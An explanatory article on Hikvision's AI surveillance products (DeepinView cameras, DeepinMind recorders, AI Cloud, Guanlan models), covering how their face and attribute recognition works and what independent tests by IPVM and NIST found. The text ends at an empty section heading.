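# Hikvision's AI video analytics: DeepinView, DeepinMind and AI Cloud

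## How Hikvision added deep learning to its cameras and recorders

Hikvision is a Chinese manufacturer of video surveillance equipment, based in Hangzhou. Since 2016 it has been building products around deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples to distinguish one kind of thing from another. Its DeepinView cameras run such networks internally. Its DeepinMind recorders and servers analyse video or pictures from cameras. AI Cloud is a 2017 design for dividing storage and analysis between cameras, local servers and a central data centre.

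Hikvision dates from 2001, and its shares have traded in Shenzhen since 2010. Its revenue in 2025 was RMB 92.5 billion (about US$13 billion), almost the same as the year before, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and its net profit was RMB 14.2 billion. It had 57,202 employees, 26,806 of them in research and technical jobs. About 29% of revenue came from its main business abroad, according to Hikvision's (2026) summary of the results. Growth has since picked up, with revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rising 12.6% from a year earlier to RMB 74.0 billion, according to the company's third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026). The Chinese state controls Hikvision through the electronics group China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which is its "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities filings for whoever ultimately controls a company. CETHIK Group,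 the largest shareholder, holds 37.28% of the shares, and it and two other CETC bodies acting in concert with it hold about 42%.

### Why leaves and shadows set off alarms

Long before 2016, cameras were analysing their own video with software that automatically detects objects, people or events, which the trade calls video content analytics. A typical older intrusion detector kept a running estimate of the empty scene, subtracted it from each new frame, and grouped the changed pixels into blobs. Engineers wrote rules that raised an alarm when a blob was tall enough, moved fast enough and crossed a line drawn on the picture.

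An engineer had to choose every feature in such a rule, whether size, proportions, speed or direction, and none of these is enough to identify a person. A branch moving in the wind changes pixels, as does a cloud's shadow crossing a car park, and a cat close to the lens can fill as much of the frame as a man at the fence. Tightening the thresholds prevents some of these false alarms, but the system then starts to miss intruders who crouch or move slowly.

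Hikvision blamed much the same things (animals, leaves, shadows, changes in lighting) when it launched its first deep-learning recorder. Keen Yao, a vice president in its international business, added that the accuracy of older in-camera analytics depended on "strict requirements for a scene's background". The weakness is real and follows from the method, although Yao was selling the replacement.

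A deep learning network learns the features that distinguish a person from labelled pictures, so engineers don't have to write them down. During training, the network labels each picture. Whenever its answer differs from the correct label, the training program adjusts the numerical weights that connect the network's layers to reduce the error. After this has been repeated over a very large number of pictures, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a pair of shoulders. A system can then test whether a moving blob resembles the people in the training pictures, which a shadow mostly does not.

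Deep learning systems still make mistakes, but in situations the training pictures covered badly, perhaps an odd camera angle, heavy rain or a person half hidden by a hedge. These mistakes are harder to predict because there is no longer a written rule to inspect.

Hikvision's own explanations from this period give a poor picture of how its deep learning worked. A 2017 Hikvision article described deep learning as incorporating 'unsupervised or "self-learning" principles', and the launch text for the recorder described the device itself as learning to recognise people. But in Hikvision's training slides from about 2020, the first step for a customer producing a new algorithm on its platform was to collect and annotate images. This is supervised learning, in which humans supply the answers. The launch text doesn't describe any training at the customer's site either. A recorder can work well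 using a network that the manufacturer trained beforehand, but it is not learning in the sense the advertising suggests.

### From the 2006 algorithm team to ImageNet

Hikvision dates its work on video analysis to 2006, when it set up its first algorithm team. According to the training slides, it released its basic algorithms between 2007 and 2012, for tasks such as counting passengers, detecting traffic incidents and protecting cash machines. It turned to deep learning in 2013, with number plates and faces among the first subjects. Hikvision also gave 2006 and 2013 as the starting years when it announced AI Cloud. The early dates rest on the company's own account of its history.

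In 2016 a team from the Hikvision Research Institute came first in scene classification at the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, then the best-known annual contest in computer vision. The task was to name the kind of place in a photograph. The organisers' slides, *Challenges for Deep Scene Understanding* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), list 8 million training pictures in 365 categories, including rainforest, shoe shop and train station platform, and 328,500 test pictures, 900 for each category. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had checked the labels in three rounds.

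Programs could offer up to five guesses per picture because, according to the rules on the ImageNet site, one place can fit several names, such as a bar that is also a restaurant. The slides include an example of a miss, a picture labelled "aquarium" for which the five guesses were restaurant, ice cream parlor, coffee shop, pizzeria and cafeteria.

Twenty-seven teams made 92 valid submissions. Hikvision's best entry missed on 9.01% of the pictures. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University came second at 10.19%, and one from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security came third at 10.30%. The organisers' baseline, a single standard 152-layer network, missed on 14.93%.

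So Hikvision had people who could train networks as well as anyone in that contest. It is less clear what this meant for its cameras. In a statement of 13 October 2016, Hikvision (2016) quoted Shiliang Pu, an executive of the institute and a member of the winning team, who expected the results to carry over to vehicle detection, number plates and face recognition, among other things. Some carry-over is likely, since engineers routinely adapt one network design to a new task. But telling a corral from a windmill in a still photograph is very different from detecting a man by a fence at night, and an alarm system can't make five guesses, as contest entries could.

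In the 2017 article, Hikvision wrote that an algorithm performs better the more layers it has. But a few lines later, it said the team behind the winning entry had succeeded with "not-so-deep" networks, which performed better after considerably less training time. The second statement is more relevant to a camera maker, because each extra layer requires more computation and therefore more power.

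### Fitting a network into a camera

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplications that a chip can carry out side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for drawing images on screens, do this far faster than the general-purpose processors in older recorders. To show how far the hardware had come, Hikvision's article recalled an experiment from 2011 that took 1,000 machines and 16,000 processors, and said that a few GPUs could now do the same. (The article credited Google's DeepMind with simulating a billion neurons. It was in fact the Google Brain team, and the billion were connections.)

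A surveillance camera is a small sealed box, often mounted in the sun, that usually draws its power through the data cable. The most common standard for this, Power over Ethernet, delivers about 13 watts to the device, which any analysis chip has to share with the image sensor, video encoder and night-time lamps. The housing also has to shed the heat the chip produces. For these reasons, cameras had usually sent their pictures to a server to be analyzed by a deep network.

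On 24 October 2016, the Californian chip company Movidius (2016) announced that its Myriad 2 chip would go into a new line of Hikvision cameras and run deep neural networks inside them. The trade magazine Vision Systems Design reported that the chip had 12 programmable cores for vision work and could perform on the scale of a trillion calculations per second using about 1 watt, which was low enough for a camera. The camera could then classify a car model or check for a seatbelt itself, without waiting for a server or constantly sending full video for analysis. The first products were to appear at a Beijing trade show the next day.

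Movidius also wrote that Hikvision had reached "up to 99% accuracy" in such applications. It did not define accuracy or give the test set or conditions, so the figure is of little use.

The partnership with NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, produced a different device. *Hikvision And Nvidia Jointly Release Smart Binocular Video Recorder* (2016), a trade-press item of 2 November, reported its launch at a forum in Beijing. Despite the name, it was a two-lens camera joined to a GPU module, NVIDIA's Jetson TX1. According to SecurityInformed, it could analyse behaviour, gather traffic statistics, describe people's visible features and recognise faces, and its makers intended it for banks, shopping malls, scenic areas and other public places. In September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that the company planned to work with Hikvision and other Chinese security companies.

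Both chip suppliers were American, and Intel had already agreed to buy Movidius. In October 2019 the United States put Hikvision on an export blacklist, and there is little public information about its chips after that. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* described a Chinese government contract from December 2022 that specified Hikvision equipment with NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA replied that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". In its latest annual report, Hikvision says only that its AI servers accept "various domestic and foreign GPU computing cards", and does not specify whose chips its cameras use now.

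### The product launches

Hikvision has since dated its "full range" of deep-learning products to 2016. That date fits the devices it showed in Beijing, but it launched the DeepinMind and DeepinView lines internationally a year later. Hikvision's article *Deepening the value of surveillance*, dated 11 July 2017, used both names and promoted the technology before either line launched.

Hikvision added deep learning to its recorders before its cameras. *The DeepinMind embedded NVR took inspiration from human brain*, Security Solutions Media's reprint of a company release, is dated 30 August 2017 and describes the iDS-9632NXI-I8/16S. This network video recorder (NVR) stored video from up to 32 network cameras and had a GPU to analyze it. Its main job was to filter out false alarms by rechecking intrusion alarms and discarding those no person had caused. Hikvision claimed an accuracy above 90%.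 The commercial idea was that customers could replace their old recorder and keep their ordinary cameras.

Hikvision planned a US release for March 2018 but delayed it. The company told IPVM, a US trade publication that tests surveillance products, that IPVM's test report was a factor in the delay.

Hikvision introduced AI Cloud next, on 28 October 2017, at a forum in Shenzhen the day before the CPSE security trade show. Hu Yangzhong, then chief executive, argued that sending everything to a data centre clogged the network, and that a camera with its own algorithms could pick out a person or a vehicle and send only that. The name is a little misleading, since much of the point was to move work from the cloud to cameras and local recorders.

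Three days later Hikvision (2017) announced the DeepinView cameras to international customers. They could detect human bodies, recognise faces, count people and read number plates, and their traffic functions included detecting red-light running and illegal U-turns. The company credited "high-speed GPU processing" without naming a supplier. Myriad 2 is not a GPU, so the previous year's Movidius deal may not have led directly to these cameras.

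The next step that matters here came on 2 July 2020, when Hikvision (2020) introduced a DeepinView subseries with several algorithms in each camera. Some models read number plates and also recorded a vehicle's make, colour and direction. Others offered a choice of six functions:

- face recognition
- face counting
- hard hat detection
- perimeter protection
- queue management
- detection of several types of target at once

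The user could switch from one function to another as needs changed, and Hikvision credited better AI chips for this. But the need to switch suggests that computing power inside the camera was still limited. In the training slides from about the same time, the cameras that could run several functions together were the more advanced 8 Series.

### The names in 2026

Hikvision still uses the DeepinMind name. Its annual report for 2025 describes a DeepinMind Pro recorder with AcuSeek, a newer function for searching video by typing a description, and says the company has completed more than 5,000 projects with it in China. Hikvision also has a DeepinMind AIOP recorder for safety inspections and versions for petrol stations, mines and other industries. The evidence that DeepinView is still on sale is weaker. The company's English-language website kept "Deepinview cameras" as a news heading in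 April 2026, so the line is probably still sold.

Hikvision's newer selling point is Guanlan, a family of large AI models it launched in 2023. Tim Yen, who runs Hikvision South Africa, told an industry event that the company builds these models into its devices so that processing happens locally (Gibson, 2026, *AI turns security cameras into an intelligent IoT network*). Movidius and Hikvision had made the same case for Myriad 2 ten years earlier.

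Hikvision now presents its strategy as "AIoT", short for artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things, instead of "AI Cloud". It has also changed how it describes itself. In 2017 it called itself a supplier of video surveillance products, and by 2020 an "IoT solution provider with video as its core competency". The trade-press item *Hikvision AIoT to transform industrial digitalisation* (2026) calls it a "global pioneer in AIoT solutions". The engineering has changed less than these descriptions. Hikvision's annual report now describes a "cloud-edge-end" architecture, but it still puts the recorders and analysis boxes in a "domain" tier between the cameras and the "cloud center", much as AI Cloud did in 2017.

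## What the product documents say about faces, attributes and AI Cloud

Hikvision's products recognise faces in the same sequence of steps whether the processing runs on a camera, a recorder or a server. Hikvision's training slides from about 2020, *AI Products Introduction*, give the fullest account. They name the steps and show what customers can build on them. They don't describe the neural networks used, but the general method is standard across the industry.

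### From a video frame to a match

The first step is detection. A network scans each frame and draws a box around anything it classifies as a face. Tracking then links these boxes from one frame to the next. At 25 frames per second, a man who takes four seconds to cross a lobby appears in about 100 frames, and tracking lets the system treat the 100 boxes as one person.

Grading then scores the quality of each picture of the face. The slides don't list the criteria, but systems of this kind usually favour a large, sharp, evenly lit face turned towards the camera. Capture keeps the best picture. The later steps process this one still picture instead of four seconds of video, which accounts for most of the reduction in computing.

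Next comes face modelling, in which another network turns the picture into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred of them. Engineers train such a network on many pictures of the same people, until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. Comparing two faces is then simple arithmetic. A common measure for two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity:

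similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. The answer is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system runs this comparison against every picture in a face library, a stored set of known faces. If the best score is above a threshold, the system reports a match and can raise an alarm.

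One slide shows a captured picture compared with a passport picture, with a similarity of 97.67%. This is a score on the product's own scale, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. Its meaning depends on how high pictures of two strangers usually score, which Hikvision does not give.

### What customers can do with a match

A watchlist alert, which Hikvision calls a list or blacklist alarm, goes off when a captured face matches one in a chosen library. The library can hold the faces of suspects or valued customers, and Hikvision suggests both uses to shops and banks.

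A stranger alarm, unlike a watchlist alert, goes off when a face matches nobody in the library. Hikvision recommends it for places such as vaults, laboratories and warehouses. If the system fails to match a face because the person is looking at the floor, the watchlist alert misses a wanted man, and the stranger alarm goes off for an employee. A higher threshold makes matches less likely, so it reduces false watchlist alerts but increases false stranger alarms.

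The high-frequency alarm doesn't need a library of known people. The system compares each new face with all the faces it has already captured, counts each person's appearances and raises an alarm when they reach a set number. According to the slides, this can find a "potential criminal" for the police or a likely buyer for a luxury shop. The count can't show whether someone is planning a robbery or works next door.

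Other functions run when an operator makes a query. One-to-one comparison measures how similar two pictures are, for example to check a traveller against a passport. Identity verification identifies a person by comparing one picture with a library, which Hikvision says is usually a library of criminals or a population database. Search by picture looks through past captures to find out where a person has been. It returns similar pictures with their times and places, and a server can draw the route on a map.

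The most far-reaching function is the personal archive. The software sorts all captured faces into groups that appear to show the same person, and keeps a file for each group with the time and place of every sighting. A person doesn't have to be a suspect or be known by name to have a file. Hikvision's example has a file for "Jack", whom three cameras captured within five minutes, and files for "Pedestrian A" and "Pedestrian B". If an operator later identified Pedestrian A from a single picture, the name would apply to the whole history in the file. The example also seems to list a sighting of Pedestrian A in Pedestrian B's file, which is probably a typing error, though a sorting error by the software would look much the same.

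The slides describe a privacy function that covers faces or bodies with a mosaic in live or exported video. Hikvision marks it as a customisation for its recorders and its HikCentral management software, so it was not a standard feature of either.

### Attributes and structured data

Often an investigator has no picture of a face, only a description. Attribute analysis labels a person or vehicle by visible features, and an operator can then filter recordings by those labels. The slides list five attributes for faces:

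- gender
- age
- glasses
- smiling
- wearing a mask

Ethnicity is not on this list for international customers, although The China Project reported on Hikvision cameras that tracked Uyghurs.

For the rest of the body, Hikvision's November 2021 blog post *DeepinView Cameras Deliver Deep Learning Technology for Proactive Security Responses* adds hats, backpacks, shopping bags and the colours of a person's top and trousers. *Easily Search Video for Specific Attributes*, a 2021 Hikvision flyer for the North American market, gives a total of up to 15 attributes from a fixed list. For vehicles, the cameras read the number plate and record the make, colour and direction of travel. According to Hikvision's *Vehicle Analysis*, these other details are useful when the plate is unknown.

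The labels form structured data, a table with a row for each sighting. A row might record a white van, its plate, its direction, the camera and the time, with a link to the matching piece of video. A computer can search millions of these rows in moments, whereas a person has to watch raw video. *Hikvision AI Cloud intelligent IoT architecture for enhanced video surveillance*, a promotional text on the trade site SourceSecurity, estimates that a medium-sized city produces video equal to 100 billion photos a day, which would take one person more than 100 years to browse. This estimate is generous about human speed, since finishing in 100 years would mean looking at about 32 photos a second without sleeping. At one photo a second, it would take over 3,000 years.

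A wrong label in the table can hide a row from a search. If the software records an orange coat as red, a search for orange coats will miss it, and the operator won't be alerted. Combining attributes makes this worse. If each label were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a search on five attributes would find the right person only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 90% is an assumption, because Hikvision gives no error rates for attributes. In its flyer, Hikvision warns only that certain attributes need a camera at the recommended height and in the recommended light for the best accuracy.

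The flyer also advertises "no automatic identification" as a privacy benefit. That fairly describes attribute search on its own, which finds people by traits such as a blue jacket without naming them. But the same camera and recorder families offered face recognition, so the protection depends on which functions the customer buys and switches on.

### One face on its way through AI Cloud

AI Cloud, the three-layer design of 2017, determines where all this work happens. Hikvision's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) justifies the design with the example of a network of 100,000 cameras, which produces about 30 petabytes of video a month. That is 10 gigabytes per camera per day, or a little under one megabit per second. This rate is low for high-definition video, so the real volume could easily be several times larger. Even at Hikvision's figure, sending all the video to a single data centre would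 require more than 90 gigabits per second of network capacity.

Suppose a woman walks into a railway station past a DeepinView camera, which is part of AI Cloud's first layer, the edge nodes. The camera detects her face, tracks it, grades the pictures and captures the best one. Some DeepinView models can also compare her face with a library themselves. Hikvision sold that arrangement as a cheap system for small sites, with watchlist alerts but no stranger or high-frequency alarms.

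In a larger system, the picture goes to the second layer, the edge domain, which is a recorder or server in or near the station. The recorder models her face, compares it with the libraries it holds and raises any alarm without waiting for a distant data centre. It also stores the picture, the record of the sighting and the video.

The third layer, the cloud center, receives data from many edge domains "on demand". Hikvision compares the edge domain to a football midfield because it determines which data to pass on, when, and how much to process it first. Software at the center combines the sightings with other records. The diagram in Hikvision's AI Cloud brochure includes data on personnel, vehicles, flows of people, construction and business, and lists "relationship mining" and prediction among the uses. Depending on the customer's application, the record of the woman's visit to the station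 may become part of an analysis of whom she travels with, or it may never leave the building.

The bandwidth saving is large at this last stage. If the camera captured 2,000 faces a day at 50 kilobytes each (plausible figures, but not Hikvision's), the pictures would total 100 megabytes, a hundredth of the 10 gigabytes of video. The saving between the camera and the recorder is less certain, because the camera still has to send the full video if the recorder is to store it. The slides describe sending only face pictures as an option for poor networks.

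The center can receive less data and still get as much information about people, because the most revealing parts of a recording (a name, a place and a time) take up almost no space.

Hikvision has not always described the layers consistently. The brochure places network video recorders in the edge domain and, in the same sentence, calls them edge nodes. Hikvision's *AI cloud*, a web page still online in 2026, describes the edge domain as forwarding "the video data" to the center, which the design should avoid, according to the annual report. The annual report is the more careful document, and its version makes better engineering sense.

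### How many cameras each device can handle

The slides give capacities for DeepinMind recorders with two types of camera. A face-capture camera does the early steps, including finding the faces, and sends finished pictures to the recorder. An ordinary camera sends only video, so the recorder has to find the faces as well.

| DeepinMind model | Face pictures in libraries | Face-capture cameras | Ordinary cameras |
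|---|---|---|---|
| iDS-67xx | 100,000 | 8 | 8 |
| iDS-76xx | 100,000 | 8 | 4 |
| iDS-77xx and iDS-96xx | 100,000 | 16 | 8 |
| iDS-96064 | 500,000 | 24 | 12 |
| iDS-96128 | 500,000 | 48 | 24 |

On every recorder model except the smallest, moving the early steps of face recognition into the camera doubles the number of cameras the recorder can handle. A shopping centre that wants face recognition on 48 ordinary cameras needs two of the largest recorders, which can handle 24 each. If it replaces the cameras with face-capture models, it needs only one. If the existing cameras still work well, replacing them would probably cost more than buying the second recorder.

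A recorder may be able to analyse fewer cameras than it can record. The recorder in the 2021 flyer takes 32 cameras but can label attributes on only eight. When DeepinView cameras did the labelling, Hikvision offered the attribute search on a standard recorder with no channel limit, though the customer still had to buy a licence for it.

Servers handle more, and according to the slides, one could recognise faces from 60 ordinary cameras or process 360 pictures a second from face-capture cameras. The shopping centre's 48 ordinary cameras would fit on one server, with room for 12 more. A cluster of up to five servers could handle up to 300 ordinary cameras or 1,800 pictures a second. The number of face-capture cameras a server can support depends on the crowd. It could support 360 if each camera captured one new face a second, but only 72 at busy entrances where each captured five.

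The slides list the personal archive as a feature only of this type of server, not of the recorders. At 60 cameras per server, the 100,000-camera network in the annual report would need about 1,670 servers if all its cameras were ordinary ones. For city-scale projects, Hikvision offered a different arrangement, with separate clusters for recognition, data and pictures and no limit on the number of servers.

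Hikvision's 2026 product page shows that the DeepinView line is still on sale. According to the page, a switchable model can run up to two functions at once, such as reading number plates and guarding the edge of a car park, but only one when computing resources are insufficient.

### What Guanlan changed

TechIntelPro's *Hikvision unveils Guanlan large-scale AI models* (2025) reported that Hikvision presented its large Guanlan models to international customers in June 2025. These models have far more adjustable weights than the older networks and learn from much more data before engineers adapt them to a particular job. Hikvision's *Guanlan large-scale AI models* describes vision models, which improve detection, and multimodal models, which handle pictures and text together. The family also includes models for radar, fibre-optic and X-ray data.

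The biggest change for users is AcuSeek, which lets them search by typing a description. Hikvision (2025) announced a recorder in June that accepts phrases such as "person walking a dog" or "white van". The method resembles face comparison. A multimodal model turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in what Hikvision calls a shared vector space, where a picture of a man with a dog is close to the words for it. The recorder can look for the stored pictures closest to the typed phrase.

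Attribute search could only use labels that Hikvision had defined in advance. With AcuSeek, an operator can search for a wheeled suitcase or a small cart even if nobody created a category for it. The drawback is that a search for someone walking a dog always has a closest match, even if no one walked a dog past the camera. The system therefore needs a cut-off, or the operator has to judge the results.

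In September 2025, Hikvision added AcuSeek to HikCentral Professional, its management software for larger organisations, and to the Hik-Connect 6 app (Hikvision, 2025). Hikvision's example was a search for red vehicles that left by the East Gate in the last five days. The software needs the picture only to identify the red vehicles. It takes the place from the camera names and the time from the recording, so searches by place will work less well for customers who haven't given their cameras useful names.

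DeepinViewX applies the large vision models to guarding a perimeter, and runs them inside the camera. At its launch in July 2025, Hikvision (2025) stated these gains over "traditional AI cameras":

- 90% fewer false alarms
- 50% fewer repeated alarms for the same target
- a detection range of up to 140 metres by day, twice as far as before

All three figures are Hikvision's own, and the company did not name the cameras it compared or describe the test sites. On a later product page, Hikvision attributes the 90% to laboratory testing and in one place writes "up to 90%". It also claims a 99% reduction compared with conventional cameras, based on project test data. The two figures are compatible, because Hikvision had already credited its earlier deep-learning products with removing 90% of false alarms in a brochure for the US market, and removing 90% of the remainder leaves 1%. It is unclear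 whether anyone measured the 99% directly. Neither figure measures how many real intruders the cameras missed, and a camera can reduce false alarms by raising fewer alarms of any kind.

The longer range comes partly from optics. One DeepinViewX model has three lenses, which reach about 30, 60 and 120 metres. Hikvision says the camera covers four times as much as one with a standard 4 mm lens, which matches the ratio of the distances, 120 metres to 30. The area covered is not four times as large, because the longest lens has a 13-degree view and sees a strip only about 27 metres wide at 120 metres.

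In 2026 Hikvision extended Guanlan to video compression. The model picks out people, vehicles and other important objects, keeps their detail and compresses the background more heavily. Hikvision said in May that this could halve the number of hard drives. Hikvision's *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), a September release, put the average saving at 30% to 50%. The saving will probably be largest in scenes with little movement. Heavy compression destroys detail permanently, so if the model treats a bag left by a wall as background, investigators can't recover the lost detail later.

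The September release also introduced HIKO, an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language. An operator can ask it to raise an alert when a passageway is blocked, or ask "Where did the man in the blue shirt go?" To answer that question, Hikvision says, HIKO reconstructs the man's complete path from video, door records and number-plate readings. The 2020 personal archive did something similar by matching faces. HIKO can start from just a shirt colour, but door records often include the cardholder's name, so the search could still identify him.

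## What independent tests found

Hikvision's first deep-learning recorder rechecks intrusion alarms to filter out false ones, and the company claimed this filter was more than 90% accurate. How good that figure is depends on what Hikvision counted to calculate it.

### Three meanings of 90%

Suppose, as an invented example, that the cameras at a warehouse raise 1,000 alarms a week, 20 for intruders and 980 for cats, headlights and branches. An accuracy of 90% could mean any of these:

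- The filter removes 90% of the false alarms. The guards still receive 98 of them and at most 20 real ones, so only about one alarm in six is real.
- Of the alarms that remain, 90% are real. If all 20 real alarms survive, only about two false ones can, so the filter has to remove 99.8% of the false alarms.
- The system detects 90% of the intruders. It catches 18 of the 20, and the number of false alarms could be anything.

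Hikvision's documents support the first two meanings. On a product page, Hikvision promises "up to 90 percent accuracy in false alarm reduction", which most naturally means the share of false alarms removed. But *Deep-Learning Based NVR* (2017), a notice in the US trade magazine SDM, puts the "accuracy of alarms" at "a tested rate of above 90 percent", which sounds like the share of alarms that are real. In the warehouse, the product page's version leaves more than 40 times as many false alarms as the notice's. Neither document supports the third meaning, although a buyer worried about burglars could easily assume it.

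The words "up to" weaken the claim further, because they give a maximum but no minimum. Hikvision also claimed a capture rate of "up to 99%" and a recognition rate of "up to 95%" for a number-plate camera. A reader commenting on a test by IPVM said those figures held only for slower vehicles.

### The DeepinMind test of 2018

In February 2018 IPVM published a test of a DeepinMind recorder, titled *Hikvision DeepInMind Tested Terribly*. Only paying members can read IPVM's full test reports. Hikvision's reply concedes a good deal, and IPVM published it in full for anyone to read.

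IPVM had bought the recorder through ADI, a distributor of security equipment. Hikvision's head office said that it sold deep-learning products in the US only to dealers it had certified, but that someone had coded the recorder incorrectly in ADI's system, which let an uncertified dealer buy one. It called this "a big mistake, as the product was not ready like IPVM's test showed". Hikvision also admitted that its technical support had served IPVM poorly, and said that the staff had no training on the unreleased product. Its US subsidiary had chosen not to answer when IPVM tried to discuss the problems before publication.

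IPVM replied that Hikvision had been selling DeepinMind outside the United States for more than half a year and still was. This is a strong objection, because it is hard to see why a recorder that was not ready for American customers would be ready for anyone else. IPVM had asked Hikvision about this but had not yet received an explanation. SDM's notice had also advertised the "tested rate" to American dealers the previous September, five months before the test that Hikvision accepted as showing an unfinished product.

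The reply is good evidence that the recorder performed badly, because companies rarely concede bad reviews of their products. However, it includes no error rates, and later software may have fixed the faults.

### How NIST counts errors

Face recognition has had more open testing than intrusion alarms, mostly by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers send NIST compiled software, which it runs without seeing how it works. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes these programs as prototypes from developers' laboratories. NIST runs them all on the same fixed sets of photographs, most of which it withholds from developers so that nobody can train on them.

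In a one-to-many test, the software searches for a face in a library, as a watchlist system does. Some of the people searched for are in the library and some are not, which allows NIST to measure two error rates:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the library that still return a match.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the library that fail to return them.

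Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate.

Low error rates can still produce mostly wrong alerts. In a hypothetical railway station, cameras capture 10,000 faces a day, 5 of them belonging to people on a watchlist. With a false negative rate of 10%, the system raises an average of 4.5 correct alerts a day (5 × 0.9). With a false positive rate of 0.1% for the other 9,995 faces, it also raises about 10 wrong alerts (9,995 × 0.001), so more than two-thirds of all alerts point to the wrong person. If only one person on the watchlist passed through that day, the system would raise an average of 0.9 correct alerts and still about 10 wrong ones.

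### Hikvision's results in one-to-many searches

NIST has published a report card for an algorithm that the Hikvision Research Institute submitted on 30 June 2018. NIST tested it on a library of 1.6 million people, with a threshold that allowed false matches in about 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the library.

| Photograph searched | Hikvision's miss rate | Lowest miss rate | Hikvision's rank |
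|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot | 7.8% | 0.05% | 460 of 618 |
| Webcam | 13.1% | 0.56% | 407 of 578 |
| Border crossing | 15.0% | 0.13% | 380 of 499 |
| Kiosk | 39.3% | 4.3% | 321 of 451 |
| Side view | 95.1% | 4.6% | 291 of 548 |

The kiosk photographs are probably the closest of these to surveillance pictures. Travellers were looking at a touchscreen below the camera, sometimes with their heads tilted down by more than 45 degrees, and the small pictures sometimes cut off part of a tall person's face. Hikvision's algorithm missed almost two in five of these travellers. At the invented station, the same error rates would produce about 3 correct alerts and 30 wrong ones a day. A real station's watchlist would be much smaller than 1.6 million people, which should improve the ratio of correct to wrong alerts.

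The card ranks Hikvision's 2018 algorithm against much newer ones, which lowers its position, but the algorithm also trailed the leaders of its own year. When NIST checked only whether the right person came first in the results, with no threshold, Hikvision's algorithm failed on 1.15% of mugshots. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gives a figure of 0.31% for an algorithm that the Japanese company NEC submitted in 2018, even though NEC's was tested on a harder task, with a library of 12 million people.

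The difference between 1.15% and 7.8% on the same mugshots means that in at least 6.6% of searches, the algorithm ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. A detective reviewing the search results would still see that person, but a watchlist system would not raise an alert.

### First place on the "Wild" images

Hikvision did much better in one part of NIST's one-to-one test, in which the software decides whether two pictures show the same person. Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results* reported that Hikvision came first on the "Wild" images in the results of 11 September 2019, which covered 148 algorithms from about 95 vendors. NIST classes these images as less constrained pictures of people who were not cooperating with the photographer. The "wild" set in NIST's one-to-many test of the same period consisted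 of press and amateur photographs from the internet.

Hikvision still held first place six months later. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) lists its March 2019 algorithm as rejecting 2.71% of genuine pairs. The runner-up, from Imperial College London, rejected 2.73%, and the tenth-placed algorithm 2.79%. Hikvision's lead was very narrow, with less than a tenth of a percentage point separating the top ten.

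The same algorithm came 63rd on mugshots. It rejected 0.93% of genuine pairs, compared with 0.27% for the leader, SenseTime. It came 51st on visa photographs at the strictest threshold, and 38th when comparing visa photographs with pictures from border crossings. By then NIST was ordering its public table by average rank across several sets of images, to reward algorithms that did well on all of them.

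The threshold for the Wild images was also too loose for a watchlist. It let through one in 10,000 pairs of different people, which is acceptable when the software compares two pictures but not when it compares one picture with a whole library. If the comparisons are independent, the relationship is:

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

Here *f* is the rate of false matches per pair and *N* is the number of people in the library. If *f* is one in 10,000, a library of 1,000 faces would produce a false match in about 9.5% of searches. A library of 100,000 faces, the capacity of most DeepinMind recorders, would produce one in almost every search. To avoid this, a customer would have to set a much higher threshold, and the algorithm would then miss more than 2.71% of genuine matches.

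Other companies lead the latest tables. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that the top of the one-to-one table changed little in March 2026 apart from a strong new entry from the US company ROC. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reported that the French company Idemia said in August it ranked first in most one-to-many scenarios. Hikvision's 2018 algorithm stayed in the one-to-many table long enough for NIST to rank it among 618 entries, so it may still be listed, but an entry that old would be a poor guide to what Hikvision sells now.

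It may be a better guide to what some customers still use. Hikvision promised on its product page that a DeepinMind recorder "evolves" as its training data increases. But NIST reported in 2019 that face recognition software usually stays the same after installation until someone upgrades it, and that training on a customer's own pictures is unusual. In slides from June 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother listed the use of old algorithms as a risk, since newer ones improve regularly.

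### From submitted software to a camera on a street

NIST tested software that Hikvision chose to submit, and the company may not have put the same software in its products. Hikvision's one-to-one algorithm used 6.6 gigabytes of memory at its peak, more than all but three of the algorithms in the 2020 tables, and took about 0.65 seconds to model each face on a server processor. A small 13-watt camera probably could not run it in that form, so the products may have used a smaller network with different error rates.

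NIST's tests of still images also leave out the tracking and grading of faces in moving video, because they start with the picture already taken. Grother and his co-authors say the leading cause of missed matches is poor images, which can result from bad light, poor focus, heavy compression or a turned head. Changing the camera or the light can also change both error rates at the same threshold, so a threshold that works in a lobby may fail in the car park outside.

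NIST tests video separately. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) examined the recognition of people who were not cooperating with the camera. NIST called this "a difficult challenge" when it released the results. A second round, described in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (NIST, 2024), added strong outdoor light, cameras mounted high above people, scenes with several people and distances of 300 metres or more. These conditions are much closer to city surveillance than mugshots are.

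### Eight vendors in IPVM's 2023 comparison

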